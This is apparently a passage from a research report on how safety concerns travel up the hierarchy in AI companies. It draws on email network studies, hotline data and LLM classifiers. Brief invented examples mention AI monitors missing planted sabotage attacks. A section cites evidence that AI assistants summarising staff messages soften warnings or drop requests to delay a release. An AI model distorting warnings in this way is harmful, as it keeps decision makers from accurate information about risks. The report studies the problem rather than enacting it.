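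On average, 9.1% of pairs within a team exchanged at least one e-mail that month, compared with 0.2% of pairs in different teams. E-mail fell steeply as reporting distance grew, but high- and low-ranking employees exchanged more of it than a steady decline would predict. In NC State's *Teams Forge Communication Shortcuts Across Large Organizations to Keep Information Flowing*, Josephs described these links as shortcuts that carry information faster than passing it step by step through the chain of command. Some of them may be less useful than that suggests, because the researchers couldn't remove mass mail. The data did not list the recipients of each e-mail, and a few accounts wrote to tens of thousands of people.

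Josephs and colleagues conclude that information flowed up the hierarchy more often than down. For all but the four largest teams, they shuffled the message counts among pairs at the same distance 500 times and checked whether the real gap between upward and downward mail was larger than chance would produce. The gap was significant with directed reporting distance but not with signed reporting distance. Anyone who claims that communication flows well upward at an AI company should therefore specify the measure, because another reasonable one may not support the claim.

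Senior employees were also more likely to get replies than to give them, so Eve's failure to answer Dev would not by itself be evidence that she ignores safety. If she answers most other managers at Dev's level but never Dev, it is worth asking why. Microsoft's percentages probably wouldn't apply to a smaller company that does more of its work in chat, so an assessor would have to calculate a baseline for each company.

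The assessor will also need the real organisation chart. When Josephs and colleagues tried to reconstruct Microsoft's chart from email alone, two published methods did not consistently beat a crude baseline.

In *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network*, Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz (2014) mapped 25 days of e-mail between the 456 organisational units of Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the management model that Los Alamos partly follows, an employee has both a line manager and a programme manager, and each reports separately to upper management. On the technical side, though, most of the mail ran along a single chain, from research groups to programme offices to management, so the two formal routes to the top were mostly one in practice. An AI company that gives engineers both a research manager and a safety contact could also be relying mostly on one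 route without noticing it.

The Los Alamos study also gives a reason to be cautious about betweenness scores. Of the 20 units with the highest scores, 17 were operations units, a category that includes safety and the physical plant. The researchers think these units scored high because they provide services to almost everyone. In an AI company, the IT help desk might well score highest for the same reason, even though nobody would report a dangerous model to it.

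Cleaning the data is a large part of the work. In a two-week sample, Sims and colleagues found about 32,000 addresses, roughly three times the number of employees. Some belonged to automated services, and many employees had more than one. If Dev received mail at one address and wrote to Eve from another, the map would show a break where there was none. Assistants often write on a manager's behalf, so the real route to a chief executive may go through an assistant's inbox.

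### Enron and the search for signs of trouble

Neither of those studies shows what a company looks like when warnings fail. Researchers have mostly used Enron to study this, because regulators published its e-mail after investigating the company. Josephs and colleagues note that the collection covers only 158 employees, mostly in upper management, and that Enron's full hierarchy isn't public. Junior staff appear mainly when they wrote to someone whose mailbox is in the collection, so most of the lower part of the path, where a concern would start, is missing.

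Some e-mail patterns at Enron did change before its collapse. Discover's *Enron E-mails May Reveal Pre-Crisis Patterns at Large Companies* describes work by Ben Collingsworth and Ronaldo Menezes, who counted groups in which every member had e-mailed every other member. They found, without reading any messages, that the number of these groups jumped from 100 to almost 800 about a month before the company failed. Josephs and colleagues cite earlier research that also found employees e-mailed across formal positions more during the crisis. A burst of new contact might therefore be a sign of alarm, but it might equally be a sign of a merger, redundancies or a product launch. We can't tell from one collapse how often such bursts happen without a crisis.

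Aven (2015), in *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks*, compared projects inside Enron, which is a better design because all the projects belong to one company. Members of corrupt projects wrote to each other less and had fewer two-way ties than members of legitimate ones, though the difference shrank the longer they stayed on the project. Science News described the corrupt pattern as a hub with isolated spokes. But there were only three projects of each kind, according to The Daily Star's *Hub-and-spoke*. The largest corrupt project had 171 members and the smallest legitimate one had 264, according to the journal's *Erratum* (2018), so size may explain part of the difference.

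Even if the pattern is real, it would be a poor warning sign in an AI company. Companies often restrict knowledge of an unreleased model to a few people for good security reasons, and email about such a project would also be sparse and pass through a hub.

In her dissertation, *The network structures of corrupt innovations*, Aven (2010) coded the content of messages as well as using their metadata, so she could observe information travelling along ties. She notes that previous studies assumed that it travels this way.

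### From a tie to a concern

That assumption is the weak point in using metadata to study safety concerns. A tie shows that a route exists, but not whether anyone used it to raise a concern. In January 2003, foam hit the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and several NASA engineers feared that it had damaged the heat shield. One of them meant to e-mail ten managers but gave a paper copy only to his boss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger*. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. The engineer could have sent the e-mail, and no analysis of who wrote to whom would have revealed that he decided not to.

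A concern can also reach a decision maker without the information needed to act on it. CBS News reported that Linda Ham, the manager in charge of the mission, heard of a possible request for satellite images of the shuttle, couldn't find out who wanted them, and let the matter drop. She would have looked well connected on a map of who writes to whom, but the request reached her without the name of the person who could have explained it.

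A lack of upward messages is also hard to interpret. Staff may be afraid to speak up, their manager may have the authority to fix most problems without going higher, or the manager may see the chief executive every morning and have no reason to write. Christidis and Gomez Losada list a similar range of explanations for a rise in e-mail, including higher output, overwork, better communication and worse in-person communication. Calendar records would help identify the morning meetings, but would not capture conversations in the corridor or on private apps.

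Suppose a company has 50 teams, and in 10 of them people are afraid to raise concerns. Eight of those 10 send few messages upward, and so do 12 of the other 40, for reasons other than fear. An analyst who flags every quiet team will flag 20 and be right about 8. That is good enough for choosing where to hold interviews, but treating a flag as a finding that people are afraid would be unfair to the managers of the other 12.

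Replacing these invented numbers with better ones would require a study that compares network measures with concerns known from another source. No published study appears to have done this with metadata. The closest is probably *Detecting Potential Insider Threats through Email Datamining* (Okolica, 2006), which analyzed e-mail from Enron, where Sherron Watkins was a known whistleblower. Watkins, a vice president, had written to the chairman, Ken Lay, about the company's dubious accounting. Okolica used two statistical models to work out which topics each person wrote about, then looked for people interested in a sensitive topic they didn't discuss with colleagues. One of the models picked out Watkins.

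This is weak support for network measures. The models used the text of the messages, there was only one known case to find, and the method flagged between 0.03% and 1% of employees. If those percentages refer to the roughly 34,000 people with enough data, that is about 10 to 340 people, and nobody knows how many of the others had concerns. Okolica was looking for "insider threats", a label he thought could cover whistleblowers, and a company could use the same method to find and silence its critics.

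A proper test could start from the list of serious faults suggested in the previous section. For each fault, the assessor would use records from the weeks beforehand to calculate the shortest path from the person who noticed it to the decision maker. The assessor would then check whether concerns arrived less often when the path was longer or ran through a single manager. With a few dozen faults, the test could detect only a large difference.

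### Uses that don't depend on guessing motives

Until someone runs such a test, metadata is best suited to questions about the routes themselves, including whether any team has no route to a decision maker. For each type of decision, such as release or wider model access, the analyst calculates the shortest path from every relevant team to the person who makes it. The answer depends on the threshold, so it is worth trying several. In the maps that De Choudhury and colleagues drew with the loosest threshold, about 80% of people belonged to one connected group, so a safety team with no route even at that threshold is unusually isolated. Long routes also deserve attention because each extra person is another place where a concern can stop.

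Metadata can also show where a safety team depends on one person to reach decision makers. The analyst removes each person from the map in turn and checks whether any safety team loses its last route, as Ana's did when Dev left. If one does, that is a reason to give the team a second contact before the person resigns or goes on leave, not a criticism of the person, who may be passing on everything. Results for whole teams are usually enough for this, although individuals in small teams can be easy to identify.

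Comparing a company with itself before and after a reorganisation avoids some of the problems with baselines, because many of the distortions are the same in both periods. At Los Alamos, Sims and colleagues studied a recently merged research group using an algorithm that finds clusters of people who mostly write to each other. It largely recovered the two original groups, which suggests that people still wrote mostly to their old colleagues. An AI company that moves its safety testers under the head of research could check in the same way whether they still write to the safety lead three months later, or whether every route to the chief executive now runs through the person responsible for the launch. The comparison only works if the window and threshold stay the same and the company doesn't change its chat software or move offices in the meantime.

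## Finding and following a concern in the text of messages

An analyst who can read messages can see what people told each other instead of guessing. Staff write too many messages for people to read them all, so in practice a language model would search them and people would check samples of its work. No published study appears to have tested such a system on safety concerns in an AI company. The closest evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, banks that monitor their staff, and people's reviews and forum posts about their jobs.

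### A definition that people can apply

People have to label some messages by hand before anyone can judge how well a model does the job. They can't observe what a writer believes, so they need a codebook, which is a set of written rules with examples. The codebook could split the definition of a safety concern into two questions: does the message describe a possible serious harm, and does the writer say or imply that someone senior should decide about it? If both answers are yes, the message carries a safety concern. If the labeller can't tell, the label is "possible", which also has room for vague unease like that of the GPT-4o testers. These invented messages show where the rules have to do some work:

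| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The monitor misses sabotage in long tasks. We shouldn't ship until someone fixes it." | Concern | Serious harm, and a request for a decision |
| "I'd set the monitor's threshold at 0.7, not 0.8." | Not a concern | Technical disagreement with no sign of serious harm |
| "Is anyone looking at the long-task results before Thursday?" | Possible | A hint, if the results are bad and Thursday is the release |
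| "lol the monitor's asleep again" | Possible | A joke, perhaps about a real and repeated failure |
| "Write a plan to sabotage the training run." | Not a concern | A test prompt that someone pasted into the chat |

Most of these are hard to label without the surrounding conversation, so labellers should see the messages before and after. Banks have learned this from systems that search for listed words. A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* summarises interviews that Saifr, a seller of compliance software, commissioned at 16 financial firms. At these firms, word lists often trigger alerts on single messages even when the rest of the conversation is plainly harmless. Banks have since added emojis and GIFs to their lists, according to *Off channel communications in financial services*, the law firm Macfarlanes' account of findings by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Word lists would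 probably do even worse at an AI company, where staff write about sabotage and deception as part of their ordinary work.

Hints deserve particular care because people may have good reasons for using them. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) found that members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates who dissented had much less influence at later meetings. An engineer who expects to lose influence in the same way may ask a question instead of making an accusation.

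Two people should label the same messages independently, to test whether the codebook works. Suppose each labels 1,000 messages and marks 100 as concerns, but they agree on only 70 of those. They also agree that 870 messages are not concerns, so their raw agreement is 94%. That sounds excellent, although they disagree about 60 of the 130 messages that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

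$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.67$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). The labellers would then discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rules and try again on new messages.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that a model is unlikely to agree almost perfectly with people who agree only moderately with each other. In their example, four experts reached agreement above 0.85, but they were rating the specificity of students' study goals, which is easier to see in a text than a veiled warning.

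### Labelling a sample and running the model

Only a random sample of messages is representative of what staff write, but it contains very few concerns. If one message in 10,000 carries a concern, labellers will have to read about 10,000 messages to find one. An assessor therefore needs a second sample with more concerns, for example from conversations around past incidents. The assessor can use this second sample to test whether the model recognises concerns, and the random sample to test how often it raises false alarms on ordinary messages.

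The codebook then becomes most of the model's instructions, or prompt. Fang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how closely the model must agree with the human labels, and not using the final test messages in the prompt or while developing it. They also advise recording the model version, because a company can change a cloud-based model without telling anyone.

Such precautions matter because small choices can change the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks about ideology and framing. Spotting a veiled warning is probably closer to framing than to detecting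 humour. A researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the untrue hypotheses by choosing among models and reworded prompts. A company could mislead its board in the same way if it tried ten prompts and reported only the one with the highest reach rate.

Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but there is little direct evidence on this kind of text. Gelman and Hastings (2025), in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 385 real employer reviews from Glassdoor on a scale from 0 (a critical insider threat) to 1 (almost none). The models differed from a human expert by about 0.25 on average, which is more than one of the study's five threat levels. On 385 reviews that Claude had written to match a target score, the difference was about 0.09. A classifier tested on invented messages will therefore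 probably do worse on real ones. The human scores weren't fully reliable either, since they came from one person, who had to correct several of them.

One invented review contained complaints about data "manipulated to hide problems" and about having to misrepresent findings to stakeholders. Claude scored it 0.15 and GPT-4o scored it 0.10, and both scores mark it as a critical threat. As with Okolica's method, a company can use the same tool to look for warnings or for leakers.

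Sammour, Zhang and Zhang (2026) come closer to the subject of safety in *Listening to the Workforce*. They wrote a codebook for eight dimensions of construction workers' attitudes to safety, validated a language model that applied it, and ran the model on 10,346 contributions to a Reddit forum for roofers. However, the roofers were writing on a public forum rather than reporting to their bosses, and the codebook covered attitudes to safety rather than warnings about particular dangers.

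Most research on speaking up inside companies has not examined how to find and follow concerns in messages. Aalto University's *In low-hierarchy organisations, even key policy issues are discussed in Slack* describes a study of three medium-sized software companies where employees readily challenged managers in the chat program Slack. This is evidence that chat can contain real dissent, but the researchers did not test a classifier. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) reports a randomised study of about 2,000 consultants that compared conversations with an AI system, surveys run by people, and no structured way to speak up. The AI system asked consultants for their views and didn't search their chat messages.

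### Why rare concerns produce so many false alarms

Precision is the share of messages flagged by the model that contain a concern. Recall is the share of messages containing a concern that are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of messages without a concern that are flagged.

Suppose a firm's staff send 2.4 million messages a month, of which 240 contain a real concern. A model with 90% recall flags 216 of those 240. The table compares two false-positive rates.

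| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real concerns flagged | 216 | 216 |
| Other messages flagged | 23,998 | 240 |
| All flagged messages | 24,214 | 456 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |

At one minute per message, a reviewer would need about 400 hours to check the flags in the first case and less than 8 in the second, although the model is equally good at finding concerns in both. The workload differs because there are 10,000 times as many messages as concerns, so even a small error rate on ordinary messages produces far more false flags than real ones.

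Banks are in roughly this situation. FinTech Global's *AI supervision* (2026) says that actual misconduct often appears in fewer than 0.01% of company messages, and notes that a model could then be 99.99% accurate by never flagging anything. Precision measured on the wrong test set can be just as misleading. On a balanced set of 240 concerns and 240 other messages, the model with a 1% false-positive rate would raise two or three false alarms and have a precision of about 99%, but its precision on the firm's real messages would be under 1%.

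A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is very hard to achieve. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) tested whether models could pick out news that might move a share price from a mix that included irrelevant items. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly escalated about 1.0% of the irrelevant items and Claude Opus 4.8 about 24.9%. Nearly all the mistakes were on recent articles. On old documents, which are easier to dismiss, the models together made mistakes 0.6% of the time. Most office chat is probably even easier to dismiss than an old company filing, but 0.6% is still 60 times the required rate.

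Banks seem to do better than that, though not well enough to satisfy their reviewers. One large institution in the survey that A-Team Insight describes scans about 5.5 million messages a day and raises alerts on 0.1% of them, or about 5,500. Its false-positive rate, as defined here, can therefore be no higher than about 0.1%. Interviewees reported "false positive rates" of over 90%, and in some cases 99%, but they meant the share of alerts that turned out to be harmless, which implies a precision of at most 10%. Reviewers and managers spent 40% to 60% of their time on harmless alerts.

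One bank in the survey cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model. An AI company could do something similar by having a second model recheck every message the first one flags. If the second model rejected 99% of the 23,998 false alarms and kept 95% of the real concerns, reviewers would receive about 445 messages, 205 of them real. Recall would fall from 90% to about 86%. The bank's figures don't include the equivalent loss in recall, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 884,000 eliminated alerts were real violations.

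### Estimating how many concerns the model missed

Precision is easy to estimate, because reviewers can read a sample of the flagged messages. Recall is harder, because the missed concerns are scattered among more than two million messages that nobody has read. A steady flow of alerts doesn't show that the system is receiving everything it should. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes a firm that for several years wrongly believed its surveillance system was receiving all its trades. The trades that did arrive kept generating alerts, which may have convinced the firm that everything was working. An AI company could make the same mistake if a newly acquired team used a chat program that the archive didn't cover.

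Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no procedure can put a useful limit on the number of misses by checking flagged items alone. Two companies could have identical flagged messages even if one has no concerns among its unflagged messages and every unflagged message at the other is a concern. Someone who reads only the flagged messages can't tell the companies apart, and so has to give the same limit on misses for both.

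The remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged messages. If $n$ of them contain no concerns, then with 95% confidence the share of concerns among all unflagged messages is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In the example with a 0.01% false-positive rate, reviewers might read 10,000 unflagged messages and find no concerns. The limit on missed concerns is then about 0.03% of 2.4 million, or 719. Since the model found 216 concerns, its recall could be as low as 23% (216 / 935), even though its true recall is 90%.

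To show that the model missed no more than 100 concerns, which would mean a recall of at least 68%, reviewers would have to read about 70,000 unflagged messages without finding a concern. If the pool contained 24 misses, they would find at least one about half the time, which would weaken the guarantee. A better audit design couldn't avoid most of this reading, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that the number of messages to read must grow roughly in proportion to the size of the unflagged pool divided by the number of misses to rule out. An assessor could draw the 70,000 messages from a whole year, which would give an annual estimate of recall for about as much reading as a monthly one.

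Methods that take less work rely on stronger assumptions. An assessor could collect concerns that staff remember writing down, then check whether the model flags them. If it flags 45 of 50, recall is at least about 80% with 95% confidence, provided the 50 are typical of the concerns staff write. They probably aren't, because people remember their serious and explicit warnings better than their hints. Planted test messages may also be atypical.

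The overlap between several searches can also be used to estimate how many concerns they all missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies this idea to help document reviewers decide when to stop looking. If $f_1$ is the number of concerns that exactly one search found and $f_2$ the number that exactly two found, a common version of the estimate is $f_1^2 / (2 f_2)$. With 60 found once and 75 found twice, about 24 are missing (3,600 / 150). But if staff phrase some concerns so indirectly that no search could recognise them, the true number is higher.

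### From messages to concerns

The 240 messages in the example contain fewer than 240 concerns, because staff reply to each other, forward warnings and repeat themselves. An analyst has to group the messages about each fault into a thread. Reply chains, forwarded text and shared document links will connect many of them. For the rest, the analyst can use a language model to compare pairs of messages and identify those that describe the same fault, with people checking a sample of the results.

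Linking mistakes can raise or lower the measured transmission rate. If the analyst merges the engineer's warning about missed sabotage with another team's complaint that the monitor is slow, and the complaint reached the safety lead, the warning will appear to have reached the safety lead too. If the analyst fails to connect the engineer's warning with her manager's reworded version, the warning will appear to have stopped with the manager even if he passed it on. Messages are harder to link the more a manager rewords them, so the threads that are easiest to follow also tend to have the highest fidelity.

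Missed messages also bias the transmission rate upward. Suppose the 240 messages come from 60 concerns, of which 30 reached the decision maker after seven messages each and 30 stopped after one. The analyst can trace a whole thread from any message in it. A model with 60% recall will almost certainly flag at least one message from each long thread, but only 18 of the 30 single messages. The transmission rate then appears to be 30 / 48, or 63%, when it is really 50%. At 90% recall, it would appear to be 53%. The model is most likely to miss concerns that someone mentioned once and then dropped, which are the ones that matter most here.

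### Comparing the first version with the last

Once the thread is in order, the analyst can score how faithfully each message repeats the engineer's warning. The warning had four elements: the fault, the figure, her confidence and her request to hold the release. In the table, an element scores 1 if the message keeps it, ½ if the message weakens it, and 0 if the message omits it. The team lead's message was invented for this table, and the manager's summary is the one from the start of the report.

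| Version | Fault | Figure | Confidence | Request | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead: "The monitor missed four of ten planted attacks. We may want to delay." | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 63% |
| Manager: "Monitoring has some gaps, which the team is working on." | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13% |

The equal weights are arbitrary, since losing the request to hold the release probably matters more than losing the engineer's confidence. Reporting which elements went missing, and where, is therefore better than reporting just the average. The scorer should also note additions, such as the statement that the team was working on it. The engineer never wrote that, and the added reassurance may have done as much damage as the missing figure.

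A checklist like this is more reliable than asking someone to find any errors in a summary. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people who marked errors in the same summaries often disagreed about where the errors were, and the language model Gemma 3 agreed with them even less. Asking a model to rate the severity of each version separately is also risky. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a news headline could raise four models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale, and another rewording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Supplying the full article reduced the bias by 54% to 80%. The scoring model should therefore see the original warning and any attached test results along with the summary.

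The best published test of this kind of comparison uses the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, which releases a short statement after each meeting and a full transcript five years later, so researchers can see what the statement left out. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score 3,728 sentences from statements and 5,691 contributions by speakers in transcripts from 1994 to 2016. The scale ran from dovish (favouring lower interest rates) to hawkish (favouring higher ones), and a document counted as containing dissent if it had at least one dovish score and one hawkish score. GPT-4 found dissent in 82% of transcripts but only 47% of statements. When a statement contained no dissent, the transcript for that meeting did more than 69% of the time.

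Those percentages depend heavily on GPT-4's accuracy, because one wrong score can make a unanimous meeting look divided. The transcripts have roughly 30 speakers per meeting. If GPT-4 misclassified one hawk in 50 as a dove, it would find dissent in 45% of meetings where all 30 speakers were hawks (1 − 0.98³⁰). On whole statements, its agreement with human labels was modest, with an F1 score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. It rarely confused hawks with doves, though, and mostly erred towards neutral. A model that erred this way would understate how strongly an engineer had worded a warning.

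Formal votes can't show how accurate such measures are. Tsang and Yang, in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a model on votes and transcripts from 1976 to 2018 and found that members often had reservations but rarely voted against the decision. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) compares another index of hidden dissent with recorded votes and finds a correlation of only 0.23. The correlation would be low if members kept their disagreements out of the vote, but also if the index partly measured something else. An AI company would have the same problem if it checked a classifier only against formal reports.

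The Fed is also an easier case than a company. Its transcripts contain everything that members said in the meeting, on a narrow subject, and its statements are public documents that are supposed to express a common position. Peskoff and colleagues quote Daniel Tarullo, a member who explained in 2016 that he had abstained instead of dissenting because the committee needed to show it could agree. A manager writing a summary for a chief executive doesn't have that reason to leave out disagreement. The minutes were much closer to the transcripts than the statements were, so the loss may come largely from the format. If an AI company's release committee receives one page on each model, the company could check whether a longer document preserves more of the warnings. *Bargaining over Words?* (Ahn, Cook and Doh, 2025) compares Fed transcripts and statements topic by topic, a method that would also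 suit a release review covering several risks.

### When an AI assistant writes the summary

AI now writes some of the summaries that reach executives. According to Fast Company, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said he asks the company's Slackbot assistant questions such as "What are my employees upset about?" A Salesforce representative said Benioff was referring to public, company-wide channels. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* reports that large employers including Walmart and Starbucks have used the AI firm Aware to analyse staff messages.

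An AI assistant could carry a concern past three managers who would each have toned it down, but it could also tone the concern down itself. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries by four small or older models changed the sentiment of the source in about 22% of cases. For news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of all summaries. The rate among interviews that were negative to begin with must have been higher, because those percentages also count interviews that weren't. But 7% to 9% of summaries went from neutral to negative, so the models didn't always make the source milder.

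Newer models also change the meaning of what people write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models sometimes changed the writer's conclusion or removed drawbacks, even when told only to correct the grammar. In a separate experiment with 100 people, heavy use of a language model was associated with a 69% increase in the share of essays that took no side, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. AI-written reviews of scientific papers gave scores one point higher on average than human reviews. But the revised student essays contained more negative and more positive language, so an assistant might make a warning sound more emotional while dropping the request to delay.

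None of these studies used safety warnings, but an assessor could easily do so by having the company's own assistant summarise 50 past warnings, each along with a week of ordinary messages, and scoring the summaries with the same checklist. The company would also need to save the executive's question and the assistant's answer, because an assistant asked for the top three complaints may leave out the fourth. If a concern was in the assistant's source material but not in its answer, it has not reached the decision maker.

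## What reporting-channel records show, and the concerns that never enter them

Analysts have to do much less searching in reporting-channel records than in chat and e-mail. Someone who fills in a hotline's web form has already decided that the matter is serious, written it down and sent it to a person whose job is to deal with it. But staff report only a small and atypical share of their concerns through these channels.

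### What a case file holds

Suppose the engineer who found the flaw in the monitor reports it through her company's anonymous web form. Her file might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an assessor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 2 March, web form, anonymous | When the concern entered the channel |
| Category | AI safety, monitoring | Which decision it affects, and so who should receive it |
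| Original text | "The monitor missed four of ten planted attacks ..." | The starting point for a fidelity score |
| Opened by | Compliance officer, 3 March; safety lead, 12 March | Whether and when the decision maker received it |
| Outcome | Monitor repaired, release not delayed, reasons attached | Whether it got an answer |
| Closed | 1 April | Days to close: 30 |

If the model was released on 10 March, the safety lead opened the file two days after the release, even though the case looks like a success on a dashboard because the company answered the report with reasons in 30 days. Days to close is the easiest figure for companies to produce, but the number of days between when the decision maker receives a report and when they make the decision matters more here.

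Case files can show the transmission rate and the response rate for concerns that went through the channel. They can't show a voicing rate or a reach rate, because they don't include concerns that people noticed but kept to themselves. The two available rates also may not be typical of the company. In the invented company from the start of the report, staff voice 60 concerns, of which the chief executive receives 30 and answers 12. If 6 of the 60 go through the web form, and the chief executive receives 5 of those and answers 4, the files show a transmission rate of 83% and a response rate of 80%. For the other 54 concerns, the rates are 46% and 32%.

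Two entries in a file are easy to misread. "Received" usually means that the compliance office, which can't stop a release, has the report. "Closed" means that somebody has finished with the file, possibly without giving the reporter or anyone else a reason.

Counting reports instead of the problems behind them can also mislead. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a home-security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them properly, and the people who handled them didn't talk to other departments. When ADT finally looked into one theft scheme, it found that the hotline had recorded more than seven calls about it, going back two years. The scheme cost over $100,000, and the manager thought that acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

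### What two million reports show

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of such files. It covers nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock exchanges, which have had to offer employees an anonymous channel since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The researchers could see each report's category, whether the reporter stayed anonymous, how much information the report contained, how often managers opened it, how long the review took and how it ended. They could not see what the reporter had written, so they could not measure fidelity.

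Most reports (54.9%) were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, made up 15.7%, misuse of company assets 11.8% and workplace safety 8.1%. Congress required the channels for accounting concerns, but accounting made up only 0.7% of reports. That was roughly 14,000 reports, or about 14 per company, from 2004 to 2017, according to Welch and Penman (2021), in *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data*.

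Stubben and Welch also found that a higher volume of reports was associated with fewer later government fines and material lawsuits, and with smaller amounts. The two professors gave some figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system, roughly the step from an average company to one that uses it more than five in six others do, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the next year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

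The result makes more sense if companies differ mainly in how willing people are to speak, because if reports tracked the amount of wrongdoing, more reports should have meant more lawsuits. The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. A company with 25 problems whose staff report 80% of them gets 20 reports, and so does a company with 200 problems whose staff report 10%. The second company's managers haven't heard about 180 of its problems through the channel, and some of those will end in court.

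The design of a reporting system can also change the number of reports, even if behaviour stays the same. Welch and Penman report in their slides that calling the system a "help line" brings in more reports, but that investigators substantiate a smaller share of them. An AI company that renamed its hotline could therefore receive more reports without learning much about whether its staff trust it more.

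These findings don't establish that reports prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break the law less, for reasons unrelated to the hotline. According to the post, heavier users tended to be more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance used their systems less. The researchers controlled for related variables, but nobody can fully control for how honest executives are. Causation might also run the other way, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to discourage use of its hotline. Stubben and Welch point out that managers may regard the files as a paper trail for future litigants. An experiment within each company, in which randomly chosen offices promoted the channel and others didn't, would be much better evidence.

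The data came from NAVEX Global, the world's largest provider of these systems, which benefits from the finding that busy hotlines are a good sign. Carrie Penman, who presented the slides with Welch, was NAVEX's chief risk and compliance officer. These ties justify some caution but not dismissing the study, which was published in a leading accounting journal and took its data on fines from a separate organisation. A bigger limitation is that the sample includes only NAVEX's customers, and other researchers would need NAVEX's permission to check the work.

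An assessor can safely conclude from the study that a large number of reports isn't evidence of a bad company, nor a small number evidence of a good one. The statistical relationship can't be used to judge a single AI company, because nobody could see a 3.9% difference in lawsuits at one firm and the number of safety reports will be tiny. An example in Welch and Penman's slides has 2.5 reports a year per 100 employees. At that rate, an AI company with 4,000 staff would get 100 reports a year, and about 8 would concern AI safety if it took the same share as workplace safety does elsewhere. A company that averages 8 will get 4 or fewer about one year in ten by chance, so a board shouldn't read much into a fall by half.

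The slides report two other findings that bear on how to handle those eight. On average, second-hand reports were more likely than first-hand ones to point to a substantiated problem, and reports with less detail were more likely to do so than those with more. Perhaps people with first-hand knowledge more often report personal disputes, which are hard to prove either way. A compliance officer who sets aside a second-hand report with little detail may be setting aside one of those more likely to be substantiated.

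Internal records also show far more misconduct than public enforcement does. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) examined the records of several large multinationals and found more than two internally substantiated cases per company per week, or over 100 a year at each.

### Sending test reports

Files can't show that a reporting channel is broken, because a report that fails to get through is never filed. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines by using them himself. He picked 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized American companies and sent them four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, a possible bribe, harassment and discrimination. Compliance officers he consulted thought his first drafts were too precise and well formatted to pass for real reports, so he made them more casual.

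He used web forms where he could and e-mail otherwise. He had planned to telephone as well, but the people answering wrote down the same report so differently that he couldn't compare the companies' responses. A report could therefore be recorded inaccurately at the first step, before any manager handled it. He sent the inquiries in random order over two months, went back about two weeks after each one, and ignored automatic acknowledgements.

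One company in five had at least one obstacle on its telephone, web or e-mail channel. Some telephone lines were disconnected, some e-mails bounced, and some links led to the wrong page. At one company, the employee who answered the hotline told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another company accepted anonymous e-mails only from its own staff accounts. In the working paper, Soltes adds that 13% of the companies discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct, and that those with more recent violations were more likely to do so. The true share with obstacles may be higher, because he couldn't test 19 companies whose channels required a login, and he left out small companies, which are less likely to have a compliance department.

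Once a report got through, only about 10% of companies failed to respond in time, which suggests that hotlines are not mostly for show. But a response rate counts any timely answer, whether or not it is a good one. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who might later vote on the company's planning applications wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Most companies asked for more information. Of the 46 that answered outright, about half said yes and half said no.

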